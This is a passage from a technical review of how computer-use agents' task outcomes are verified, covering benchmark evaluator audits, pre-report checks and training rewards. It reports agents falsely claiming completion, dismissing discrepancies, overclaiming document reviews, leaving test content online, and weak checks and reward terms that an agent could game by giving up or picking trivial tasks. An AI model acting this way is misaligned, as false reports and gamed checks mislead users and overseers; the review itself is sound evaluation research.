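| Same programs, changed starting state | 82 of 96 | 79 of 96 |
| New programs written for the changed state | 82 of 96 | 86 of 96 |

Most programs that worked at first kept working. After rewriting, Pro had seven more fully correct programs and Flash had no more than before, but neither model's average accuracy clearly improved.

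The failures show that a reusable check should be inspected for hard-coded values that can change between runs. One task was to assign garden plot B3 to Rashida and keep its initial status. The status was "Active" when Pro wrote one of its programs, and the program hard-coded that word instead of reading the status from before each run. When the plot started as "Dormant", the program rejected runs that left it dormant and accepted one that wrongly changed it to "Active". Both Flash programs for another task hard-coded the ID of a user named Elena. After the name passed to a different user, they rejected every correct run.

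Ning and colleagues also compared stored programs with a model that made new queries to the service each time. On one set of tasks involving collections of items, the programs accepted only 3.5% of the failed runs, compared with 31.7% for the model. A program can loop through every file, whereas a model may stop after a few. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of the successful runs, while the model accepted 98.6%. The model was more accurate overall on ordinary runs, so active inspection isn't better for every kind of error.

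### Inspecting without changing anything

A verifier that inspects the application can change the state it is checking. In the invoice task, for example, opening an unread email may mark it as read, which would make a failed run look successful. On a live shopping site, a stray click could cancel the order.

VeriCUA allows only a fixed list of read commands and rejects inputs that could inject other commands. It also hashes the stored items it plans to read, once before the check and once after, and compares the hashes. This would reveal changes to those items but not to others. It reads the clipboard last because reading it disturbs the screen.

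VAGEN can click and type, so it has a greater risk of altering the evidence. To get several verdicts on the same run, Cui and colleagues restricted it to actions that leave the evidence unchanged. It could then repeat the inspection on one machine without resets between inspections. A majority vote over these verdicts improved accuracy, which suggests that most checks don't require changing anything.

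### What it costs

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script. Writing the checks took about half of VeriCUA's time, while inspecting the app and carrying out the readings together took less than ten seconds. Working from recordings took far more tokens, since a recording may contain dozens of screenshots while a database record is short. Checking each run in *OSReward* took about 350,000 tokens, ten times as many as three ordinary judges combined.

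Reusing checks can save time. In Ning and colleagues' study, a stored program took 0.58 seconds per check, compared with 20.69 seconds for a fresh judgment by a model. Writing the program broke even after about ten uses with DeepSeek Pro and twelve with Flash.

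## How often are the state checks themselves wrong?

A count of false completion reports is only as accurate as the check that marked the runs as failed. If a shop's evaluator wrongly rejects an order, an agent that truthfully reported "order placed" is counted as having made a false claim. In a July 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong.

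### The audit of 150 failures

The audit used existing public recordings. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots and labelled the run as a genuine failure, an evaluator error, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 runs where the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus a sample of 30 where they had agreed. Only the models labelled the other 46 runs.

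The paper gives the interval in the last row. The others are calculated from its counts by the same method.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Evaluator wrong | Task broken | Share of verdicts wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
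| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 10.4–22.0% |

WorkArena's checks made no errors in 24 runs, which is encouraging for checks that read database records, but with so few runs the true error rate could still be above 10%. If WorkArena and WebArena had the same error rate, all five errors would fall in WebArena about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. The database may not be the only reason for it. A WorkArena task typically specifies the value of every field in a form, which leaves little room for interpretation, while many WebArena tasks ask for an answer in words. In all five WebArena errors, string matching wrongly rejected an answer.

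AssistantBench runs agents on the open web, and its errors came from broken search engines and CAPTCHAs rather than from its checker.

The measured error rate also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 shared runs, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one of the human groups marked 20.2%. All the reviewers worked from recordings, so they might wrongly overturn a verdict if, for example, a document looked right on the screen but the agent had never saved it. This problem is most likely to affect the eight OSWorld errors.

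### From wrong verdicts to a false-negative rate

The audit gives the share of failure verdicts that were wrong. The false-negative rate is instead the share of successful runs that the checker rejected, so calculating it requires the number of successful runs.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026) report how often the state checks are wrong in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, in four settings, and people reviewed every run that the original evaluator had failed. The agent kept a structured memory of its progress in all four settings, and in two it also received a guide with hints about the procedure.

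| Setting | Passed by the evaluator | Successful after review | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

Across the four settings, the evaluator rejected 47 of 239 successful runs, or about 20%, assuming all its passes were correct. Those 47 runs are only 10% of its failure verdicts, which is lower than Dong and colleagues' 21.7% for WebArena but within that estimate's wide interval.

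Errors of this size can distort a comparison. Under the original scores, the agent with no guide seemed to complete six fewer tasks when given 25 steps instead of 15. After the review, the difference was one task.

The share of failure verdicts that are wrong should also rise as agents improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and faulty checks fail five of them whatever the agent does. If an agent receives 60 failure verdicts, about 8% of them are wrong, compared with half for an agent that receives ten.

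### Undeserved passes

Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit can't detect false positives. The WebArena-Lite review has the same limitation. Most of the evidence on false positives comes from tests in which researchers give a checker work they know is wrong.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 603 checking programs that coding models had written for office tasks in *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026). Every program gave the reference solution full marks. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make it useless at work. None of the 38 programs failed the document. The score stayed at 1.0 in 25 cases. In the other 13, the program detected the error, but the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it averaged many items.

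The same study describes weak checks that gave scores above 80% to a blank template or an unedited original file. Other checks looked for the right numbers anywhere in the output, so an agent could get full marks for unstructured text without building the requested table.

People's checks have similar gaps. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, who wrote the *Veritas* paper, also audited the official evaluators of several benchmarks. One was τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents that use tools instead of a graphical interface, and which compares databases much as BreakingWeb does. For each of 146 tasks, they derived incorrect runs from the reference solution by leaving out a step or changing a value slightly:

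- On 89 tasks, the evaluator rejected every incorrect run.
- On 33 tasks, it rejected a run that did nothing but caught only 53% of the near-misses on average.
- On 24 tasks, the reference solution doesn't change the database, so a run that does nothing passes the comparison. On 23 of these there was no other check, and the idle run got full marks.

When the correct outcome is no change, comparing states can't distinguish an agent that searched thoroughly from one that didn't search. WebArena's original "N/A" answers had the same weakness.

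In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional computer work, Zhang, Bai and colleagues confirmed faults in the evaluators for 27 of 82 tasks by running counterexamples. A model had searched the evaluators' code for possible faults, and 158 of those it reported survived a second model's attempt to refute them. Of these 158, 91 made the evaluator too lenient, 29 made it too strict, and 19 were missing checks.

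This differs from the WebArena-Lite review, where every correction went in the agent's favour, because the two methods detect different kinds of error. Reviewing failed runs can only reveal checks that were too strict. When reading an evaluator's code, it is easy to see what the evaluator doesn't check, but much harder to predict which valid solutions agents will find.

None of these results is a false-positive rate for ordinary runs. A check that ignores the headline number will wrongly pass many runs only if agents often get that number wrong. To measure the rate, someone would have to review a random sample of passed runs as carefully as Dong and colleagues reviewed failed ones.

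### Six causes

Most of the errors have one of six causes.

- The match is too strict. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find the posts that recommend a single book among the top ten in a forum about books. It correctly listed all five and failed.
- The match is too lenient. A data-processing task in *Agents' Last Exam* involves matching transactions to customers. The evaluator compares only five totals, so it gives full marks even if every transaction goes to "unknown customer".
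- The designer didn't foresee a valid route. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task to change the background of the code editor VS Code. The built-in settings weren't sufficient and the designers had labelled it infeasible, but an agent could do it with an extension.
- The task is impossible. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery information to display.
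- The site has changed. Another OSWorld task relied on exporting results from speedtest.net as a CSV file, and the site removed that option.
- An earlier run left something behind. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, warn that WebArena's tasks depend on one another and that the remains of previous runs can affect the outcome. Gan and colleagues reset the sites before their evaluation and still found one task where this may have happened. In the mug shop, if one run leaves a mug in the cart, the next agent may order two without having added the second.

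Some of these causes produce both false failures and false passes. While OSWorld labelled the VS Code task infeasible, an agent that changed the background failed, and an agent that gave up and falsely reported the task as impossible passed. *Surfer 2* describes a similar case, in which H Company's agent used the terminal to switch Chrome's language to Korean, although the benchmark listed this as impossible. Leftover state can also help an agent pass, for example if the previous run's order is still there and the evaluator checks only the final state.

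### Comparing the repairs

*WebArena Verified* made the most changes. It audited all 812 tasks, corrected reference answers, replaced substring matching and introduced the structured reports and traffic checks described earlier. Its abstract reports that false negatives fell by about 11% on the one agent it evaluated. The changes should also remove some undeserved passes, such as the one given to the agent that opened the right page but retrieved nothing.

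A drawback of exact checking is that some of the tasks had to change. In an example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the agent originally had to give the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. Now it has to give the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check that list exactly, but the agent no longer has to recognise criticism, and a complaint in a three-star review doesn't count.

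OSWorld-Verified mostly kept the tasks and changed the evaluators. About ten people spent roughly two months on more than 300 pieces of feedback, even though the original benchmark had gone through four rounds of checks and over 400 hours of work before its release. Many of the changes make the evaluators accept more solutions. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and its check now accepts the result whether or not the agent also changes the empty line between them. Other checks accept a range of colours or ignore dollar signs in currency fields.

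Each such change could also make the checks accept incorrect work, and XLANG Lab doesn't report error rates from before and after. Dong and colleagues took their OSWorld runs from this repaired version, so 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong even after the fixes. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the repair, so it doesn't show how much the repair helped.

For *Surfer 2*, Andreux and colleagues corrected the labels of 71 WebArena tasks. Some corrections only fixed spelling, while others changed the answer, such as an order count that went from 24 to 21. Their agent's success rate was 67.4% with the original labels and 69.6% with the corrected ones, a difference of about 18 tasks.

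They had also replaced WebArena's string matching with a majority vote of five model judges, both with and without the corrected labels. One reason was that 176 WebArena tasks only require the answer to include certain text, while 45 require an exact match. These changes are sensible, but the company made them while testing its own product, so its score is hard to compare with those of agents tested under the old rules.

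The WebArena-Lite review corrects individual verdicts and leaves the benchmark alone. Gan and colleagues publish the original score next to the corrected one and record a reason for each change. Their reviewers look at the evidence in a fixed order:

1. The state of the environment, where the task provides a way to inspect it.
2. The screenshots from before and after each action.
3. The record of whether each action worked.
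4. The agent's final answer.
5. The agent's own memory and analysis, which can suggest where to look but never overrides the rest.

Reviewers accept an answer in a different format, harmless extra text, a different order if the task didn't specify one, and a change that happened but was missed by the final check. They reject half-completed forms, plans the agent never carried out, and answers that no page supports. This review is slower than repairing a task because people have to repeat it for every new agent.

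It takes less work to test a check before using it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues test each evaluator on the reference solution, a run that does nothing, near-misses and harmless variations. For the mug order, the check should reject a run that does nothing, an order for two mugs, an order for a green mug and an order sent to the office. It should accept a run in which the agent looked at a teapot first. Shi, Sharma and colleagues recommend similar tests and strict pass-or-fail conditions for the facts that matter most, so that an average can't hide a fatal error.

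### When a failure counts against the agent's report

A failed check can mean several things, with different consequences for the task and the report. The table assumes the agent reported that it had completed the task.

| What a review finds | Was the task done? | Was the report true? | Whose error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required change was possible but is missing | No | No | The agent's |
| The result meets the instruction, but the check rejects its form or the route to it | Yes | Yes | The checker's |
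| The task was impossible in this environment | No | No | The benchmark's for the failure, the agent's for the report |
| Every required change is there, and so is a forbidden one | No | Yes, if it mentions only the required changes | The agent's, but only for the task |
| The evidence doesn't settle it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The third row is easy to get wrong because Dong and colleagues count broken tasks among the wrong verdicts. That is fair for measuring an agent's ability, but an agent that reports displaying the battery percentage on a machine without battery information has still made a false report. A correction to a count of false reports should therefore use the audit's figure of 10.7% of failures in which the evaluator was wrong, and keep the 4.7% with broken tasks in the count.

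This correction can be applied roughly to an earlier result from Kumar and colleagues, who counted 64 false claims of success among the 331 that their desktop agent made on OSWorld. In the audit, the evaluator was wrong in 14% of the OSWorld runs it marked as failures. If the same share held for those 64 claims, about nine would have been true, and the share of false claims would fall from 19% to 17%. The correction could be larger, because this agent solved 80% of the tasks, and wrong verdicts make up a greater share of a strong agent's recorded failures.

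Two of Gan and colleagues' cases show how to judge a failure verdict. In the first, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found a time of about three hours and 24 minutes, but its final actions were in an invalid format, and the software recorded an execution error. The agent had done the research, so the failure had more to do with how it ended the task than with its claim. In the second, the agent had to produce a sales report for February. It entered the dates but never ran the report, yet its memory recorded substantial progress. The reviewers kept the failure verdict in this case.

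An agent's confidence doesn't justify overturning a verdict. Of the 102 failures that remained after the review in the best setting, seven came from runs in which the agent had recorded 100% completion in its memory. But such a claim is a reason to look again if it includes a detail a reviewer can check, such as an order number.

Odd score patterns are also worth following up. Shi, Sharma and colleagues describe an *OSWorld 2.0* task in which a leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1. The agent had to compile a checklist from ten files, and the check compared the result with a single reference file. The strong model may have produced a valid checklist that differed from the reference, or it may have made a real mistake that the other two avoided. A reviewer would have to compare its checklist with the instruction to find out which.

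## Does a check before the final report prevent false ones?

Most of the checks described so far run after the agent has stopped. A check can also run just before the agent reports completion, while it can still act on the result. If the check fails, the agent can fix the work so that "order placed" becomes true, or change the report to say that the order failed. Developers of such checks mostly want the agent to fix the work, so they measure how many more tasks it completes, and few count false reports.

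### Rereading the record

In the simplest check, which needs no second model, the agent reloads the page or opens the order history and looks for the order before reporting. This works only if the agent looks in the right place at the right time and bases its report on what it finds.

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, seven models had to copy a file to one site of a shared storage service and confirm that it had arrived. Agents falsely reported success in 21 of 56 trials. In 20 of those 21, they had reread something first:

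| What the agent read before its false report | Cases |
|---|---|
| The target, where there was nothing | 6 |
| The status of the transfer job, which showed only that the service had accepted the job | 5 |
| A copy that did arrive, but after the 30-second deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the folder, which the agent mistook for the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

The second and fourth rows have close equivalents in an online shop. An agent might reread the message "We have received your request", or mistake last month's mug order for today's in the order history.

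An agent can also find the problem and explain it away. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes three failed command-line tasks in which the agent noticed a discrepancy during its own checks. It attributed the discrepancy to something other than its work, such as a defect in its own test, and then reported that it had verified every requirement. In all three, the official grader failed the run on the item the agent had dismissed.

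The most detailed figures also come from command-line work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, found the point in each run at which the agent first had a complete solution. They recreated the machine's state at that point, ran the official check on it, and compared the result with what the agent's own tests had concluded. Averaged over ten agents:

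- The agent tested its solution in 99.5% of runs.
- It detected 61% of the wrong solutions.
- It repaired 49% of the errors it had detected, so only about 30% of the wrong solutions became right this way.
- When its tests found no error, the solution was correct just 52% of the time.

The work after that first complete solution still raised the success rate by 25 points on average. Self-checking can therefore be well worth doing, even though a check that finds no problems is a poor reason to report success.

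### StateAct's final check

StateAct, the July 2026 system of Yang and colleagues, gives the final check to a separate model. Its main agent works mostly through code and leaves clicking to a helper. The check goes like this:

1. The main agent declares that it has finished.
2. A new model instance starts. It receives the user's instruction, word for word, and access to the machine. It can run commands and read files and pages, but the software blocks its editing tools.
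3. It doesn't receive the main agent's history, plan or reasons for stopping, so a persuasive account can't influence it. It doesn't receive the expected answer either.
4. It has to find the file or data store that the instruction names and inspect the saved result there. A correct copy in a side file that the agent made for itself doesn't count.
5. If it accepts the result, the run ends. If not, it names the problem and sends the main agent back to work, up to three times.

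This check found only eight of 14 events in a calendar whose import file was complete. In another run, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the source documents and rejected one status that came from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email, corrected the status and passed.

Yang and colleagues ran StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*. These are the final verdicts:

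| Final verdict | Task fully solved | Task not fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 0 | 3 |

Eight of the nine final rejections were right, but the check accepted 68 of the 76 unsolved tasks that reached it, a false-positive rate of 89%. Of all the tasks that reached it, 28% were fully solved. Of those it accepted, 29% were. Its acceptance therefore told a user almost nothing about whether the task was fully done. (Many of the 68 were partly done, and *OSWorld 2.0*'s own checks also make mistakes.)

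The check was more useful for sending work back. It sent back work on 28 tasks and later accepted at least 19 of them, but only six of the 28 ended fully solved. When Yang and colleagues switched the check off, the share of fully solved tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, and the average partial score fell from 61.6% to 57.5%. The drop in fully solved tasks amounts to four tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could produce.

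Yang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to reasoning that the checker shares with the agent. The check is good at catching files that are missing, unsaved, in the wrong place or in the wrong format. To catch a wrong value, the checker has to work out the right one from the same documents, and it often misreads them the same way the agent did. They estimate that a check of structure alone could have caught only 14 of the 68. Hiding the agent's account from the checker doesn't help with such errors, because the checker makes them on its own.

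### TaskVM's contract

TaskVM, the system in *Task-State Governance* (October 2026), starts by listing the values that the user wants and the values that must stay the same. When the agent reports completion, a separate call to the same model compares fresh screenshots with both lists. It also looks for visible evidence that the agent made the change, so that a value that was already there doesn't count as the agent's work. The task closes only if all these checks pass.

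The paper describes these conditions as confirming persisted state, but the verifier reads only the screen. Only the benchmark's hidden scoring program reads the applications' internal data. The paper acknowledges this limit, noting for example that a new date on a booking screen doesn't prove that the airline's system has processed the refund.

The researchers compared TaskVM with an agent that acts directly on screenshots and one that writes a plan first, all using GPT-5.6-sol:

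| System | Strict passes | Calls to the model | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 1,126 | 5.5 hours |
| Direct agent | 18 of 36 | 1,361 | 2.5 hours |
| Planning agent | 17 of 36 | 1,031 | 1.9 hours |

TaskVM passed three more tasks than the direct agent but took 2.2 times as long. The three-task lead could easily be due to chance. There were six tasks that only TaskVM passed and three that only the direct agent passed, and the two had the same result on the other 27. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time. The 36 tasks are also three variants each of 12 basic tasks, and three of the six that only TaskVM passed are variants of the same basic task, so the sample is effectively smaller than 36.

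Even a clear lead for TaskVM would not show that the verifier caused it. TaskVM also translates the screen into variables, plans differently and can undo its actions, and the researchers didn't test it without the verifier. They say the other agents often failed because they claimed to be finished too early, but they don't give a count.

### A judge with one screenshot

*Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) describes an earlier, much simpler design. After the agent stops, a vision-language model receives the task and the final screenshot, decides whether the task is done and explains why. If it decides the task isn't done, the agent receives the explanation and gets one more try from where it left off. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 built-in macOS applications, 30 for each. The tasks range from opening the calendar to filtering the App Store by free apps and opening the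 first result.

The researchers tested five judges with three agents. The judges agreed with human labels on 52% to 73% of runs, depending on the pairing of judge and agent. Random guessing would agree on about 50%, and labeling every run "done" might do better if most runs succeeded. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models would probably be more accurate.

With this feedback, success rates rose by an average of 27% in relative terms, so an agent that completed 40% of its tasks would complete about 51%. The weakest agents gained most. Because the judges were so unreliable, part of the gain could have come from the second try itself.

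### The check or the extra attempts?

Any check that can send an agent back also gives it more time to work. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *s* of its tasks. The check rejects a share *d* of the failures, and the agent repairs a share *r* of those. The check also wrongly rejects a share *e* of the successes, and the agent spoils a share *h* of those, for example by ordering a second mug. After one retry, the success rate is

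*s*′ = *s* + (1 − *s*)*dr* − *seh*

If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, a fairly good check with *d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5, *e* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.1 raises its success rate to 69.4%. If the check is replaced with a fixed message, "Not complete, keep working", which the agent gets every time, both *d* and *e* become 1. Without an explanation, the agent might repair only 30% of the failures, but its success rate would still rise to 66%, which keeps most of the gain without any inspection of the work.

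Something similar happened on coding tasks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, every agent received an automatic message that a verification pass had found its task incomplete, although none had taken place. This raised success by 4.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 5.3 on SWE-bench Verified. An automatic request to run and check the work had less effect (+2.6 and −0.5 points, respectively).

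A separate critic that could run the finished work and return specific findings raised success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench, depending on the version, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Compared with messages that simply rejected the work, the critic was clearly better on only one benchmark but much cheaper on both, at 1.0 to 1.25 times the normal cost rather than about 1.5 to 1.8 times. Unlike a critic, which can leave good work alone, a fixed message makes every agent start again.

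Extra checking can also do damage. In one of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' runs, a request to recheck led an agent to publish test content on a website, which it left there, and the agent failed. The GUI equivalent would be placing a test order and not cancelling it.

The closest evidence for GUI agents comes from *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), which used small open models on OSWorld. Lee and Choi first gave one of these a verifier that rejected premature completions and explained why. The success rate fell from 35.3% to 34.2%, and after 73% of the rejections the agent declared the task done again.

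Their own method checks whether the agent consistently chooses to stop, without judging the work. When the agent proposes to stop, the software has it propose its next action four more times from the same screen. The agent may stop only if every valid proposal is also to stop. Otherwise it has to carry out one of the other proposals. With OpenCUA-7B, success rose from 26.1% to 30.6%, and false completions per round of 361 tasks fell from 241 to 172. Only about 16 more tasks succeeded, while 45 more runs reached the step limit. A user would get fewer false reports, but more runs that end with no report.

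None of this shows that the checks in StateAct, TaskVM or *Are We Done Yet?* did nothing. To find out, their developers would need to run at least three versions with the same limits on steps and cost:

- The agent stops when it wants to.
- The software sends the agent back with a fixed message, as often as the real check would but on randomly chosen runs.
- The real check decides which agents to send back and tells them why.

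The difference between the last two would be the check's contribution. In a fourth version, the real check would choose the runs but send only the fixed message, which would separate the value of detecting the failure from the value of explaining it. None of the three papers reports such a comparison.

### Better reports from the same model

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and reports success on all 100. A check sends back 20 of the 40 failures, and the agent repairs 10 of them. The number of false reports falls from 40 to 30, but the agent still reports success on every task it fails.

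*When the Consumer Is an Agent* describes a comparison in which researchers told some agents exactly which condition had to hold and by when, and instructed them to keep checking until it did or time ran out. Failures fell from 23 to eight in 56 trials, largely because agents stopped choosing the wrong destination and more often remembered to start the transfer. Agents without these instructions reported all 23 of their failures as complete, and agents with them reported six of their eight as complete. Eight failures are too few to show whether the instructions made agents more honest about failing.

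The surrounding software can improve the reports further by marking runs that still fail the check after the retry as unconfirmed. In the example of 100 tasks, there are ten such runs. Marking them leaves 90 reports of success, of which 70 are true.

The same researchers built such a system for their storage service. A program outside the agent read the service's state every three seconds and released a completion report only once the required condition held. Otherwise it waited or sent the agent back. In 112 copying trials, half of them with an artificial delay, it released 109 reports, and later readings contradicted none of them. In 82 of those 109 trials, the first attempt failed and a later one succeeded. The first attempt also failed in the other three trials, which ended with an explicit "unverified" result. The system added 5% to 17% to model costs for the two models with separate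 bills.

This program had an advantage over StateAct's check because a person had set the exact condition in advance, so it didn't have to interpret an instruction or work out the right answer. To check the mug order this way, someone would have to specify the item, colour, quantity and address before the agent started, and the shop would have to let the program read its orders.

Those 109 reports were reliable because of the whole system, including the outside program. If a developer used the same model in a product without that program, the false reports would return unless training had changed how the model itself reports.

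## How should state checks enter the training reward?

Training can change how a model reports what it did only if the reward depends on the report. In most published training of GUI agents, the reward depends only on whether the agent did the task.

### A failed run earns zero either way

Suppose the reward is 1 if the shop's database contains the right order after the run, and 0 otherwise. As with a pass-or-fail benchmark score, a failed run then earns 0 whether the agent admits the failure or reports "order placed".

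In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method for these agents, the agent attempts the same task several times. Training strengthens the behaviour in runs that scored above the group's average and weakens it in those that scored below. Suppose the agent attempts the mug order eight times. It succeeds three times, fails but claims success four times, and fails and admits it once. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above it and each failure is 0.375 below. Training therefore discourages the honest failure as much as each false report of success.

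It may even do some harm by making the agent more likely to end any run with a claim of success, since all three runs that it strengthens end that way. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task.

### Why training may favour the claim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that some training rewards false claims. The study had agents built on 12 models review sets of documents or code, then compared their final reports with the record of what they had opened. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every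 file.

The proposed explanation is about cost. On an easy task, doing the work and reporting it go together. On a long or tedious one, the work gets more expensive while the claim stays cheap. Training could then produce false claims in either of two ways:

- The grader can't tell finished work from a convincing summary, and may even score an honest admission of a gap below a false claim of completeness.
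- The training tasks are so easy that the agent always does what it reports. The reward then never separates doing the work from claiming it, and the difference appears only on harder tasks.

The study didn't test whether training caused the false claims, but it mentions that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

A state check addresses part of the grading problem for GUI agents, because an agent that reports "order placed" earns no reward if there is no order. But an agent that honestly reports the failure still earns no more than one that falsely claims success.

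### What current training rewards

People can't write a state check by hand for each of tens of thousands of training tasks. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, have a model write each task together with a program that checks the final state. They run the program in a sandbox and send any errors back to the model. A reference agent then attempts the tasks, and people inspect a sample of those where the program and a separate reward model disagree strongly about the pass rate. The description of these filters gives no error rate for the programs that pass them. In training, a run earns 1 if the program accepts the final state and 0 if not. The resulting agent solved 56.7% of OSWorld's tasks, while the model it started from solved 41.0% with twice as many steps allowed.

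The alternative to a state check is a model that judges the recording of a run. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses one because checking the state for every task wasn't feasible. The choice of judge matters, since one candidate agreed with people on only 76.6% of runs.

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, built CUAJudge, a judge based on WebJudge's design. CUAJudge also compares the initial and final states, and must cite a screenshot or action for every requirement. They used its pass-or-fail verdicts to train small agents on six desktop applications, and their success on the application being learned rose by 3 to 29 percentage points.

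*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that divides the work among several model instances. One picks the steps that matter, one checks the screenshots before and after each of them, one looks for gaps in the evidence, and one gives the verdict. With this judge supplying the reward, a small model's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 45.3% to 51.3% after training on 96 tasks, and to 55.6% in a larger run with 1,024 tasks.

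Only one of these projects compares a judge directly with state checks as the reward. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained two small models on three groups of OSWorld tasks, using a different reward each time. They then tested every agent with OSWorld's own checks on tasks it hadn't trained on:

| Reward during training | Average success on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 29.8% |
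| State checks | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 24.1% |

Surprisingly, agents trained with SeekJudge did better than agents trained on state checks, even though state checks scored the test. The agents trained on state checks did best on the training tasks, so they may have overfitted to them, since each group had only 12 to 24 tasks. SeekJudge also grades both the run and its steps, so it can score a nearly finished run above a hopeless one, while a pass-or-fail check gives both 0. But grading can't be the whole explanation, because a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge also did better than state checks in the one setting where Wan and colleagues tried it (35.9% against 30.4%).

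State checks also contributed to the judge's reward, because the researchers had calibrated its scores on about 1,000 runs labelled by OSWorld's checks. A version calibrated on other data still had the best result in the same setting, at 36.5%.

None of these four training systems rewards the agent for reporting accurately. EvoCUA comes closest, because its training examples for impossible tasks end with the agent declaring failure. These examples teach the agent to admit that a task is impossible, but not to admit that it failed a possible one. They also leave out every action before the declaration, which might teach the agent to give up without checking whether the task is possible.

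Outside GUI work, *ParaAgent* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a judge that sees the tool results alongside the final answer and gives a separate verdict on whether the answer is faithful. A plausible answer without evidence can't earn the full reward. However, if a task has its own checking program, that program's score replaces both the judge's score and its verdict on faithfulness.

OpenAI also trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The three GPT-5.6 models in that study, which came out later, still said their review was complete in 48.4% of the cases where it wasn't. This gives little reason to expect that honesty about impossible tasks will carry over to long tasks that can be completed. It doesn't show that the intervention failed, because nobody compared the same models with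 and without it.

### Paying for a true report

The obvious remedy is to add a term for agreement between the report and the check:

reward = *T* + *λM*

*T* is 1 if the state check passes. *M* is 1 if the agent reported success and the check passed, or reported failure and the check failed. The weight *λ* sets how much a matching report is worth. With *λ* = 0.5, the eight attempts at the mug order look like this:

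| Run | Number | Reward, state only | Against the average | Reward with report term | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, reports success | 3 | 1 | +0.625 | 1.5 | +0.875 |
| Fails, reports success | 4 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Fails, reports failure | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

Success still receives the highest reward, but a false report now receives a much lower reward than an honest failure. The agent can also learn from tasks that it never completes. If all eight attempts fail and the agent reports the failure in only one, that attempt scores above the average.

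The danger is that an agent can earn *λ* by giving up at once and admitting failure. Suppose it tries instead, succeeds with probability *p*, can't tell how the run went, and reports failure to be safe. It then earns 1 if it succeeded and *λ* if it didn't, an average of *p* + (1 − *p*)*λ*. This is better than giving up as long as *λ* is below 1. If *λ* is 2, an agent that can't tell how its runs went earns more by giving up on any task where its chance of success is below two thirds.

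Even a small *λ* can reward giving up if the agent is penalized for the steps it takes. With *λ* = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1 for the steps of an attempt, the same agent should give up whenever its chance of success is below 20%.

An agent that can choose its work can also earn this reward term by picking tasks that are trivial or plainly impossible, where its report will nearly always match the check. An adaptive curriculum could hide the problem. The task generator that Xue, Liao and colleagues use breaks tasks into simpler ones when the agent keeps failing, so it would give easier tasks to an agent that gives up.

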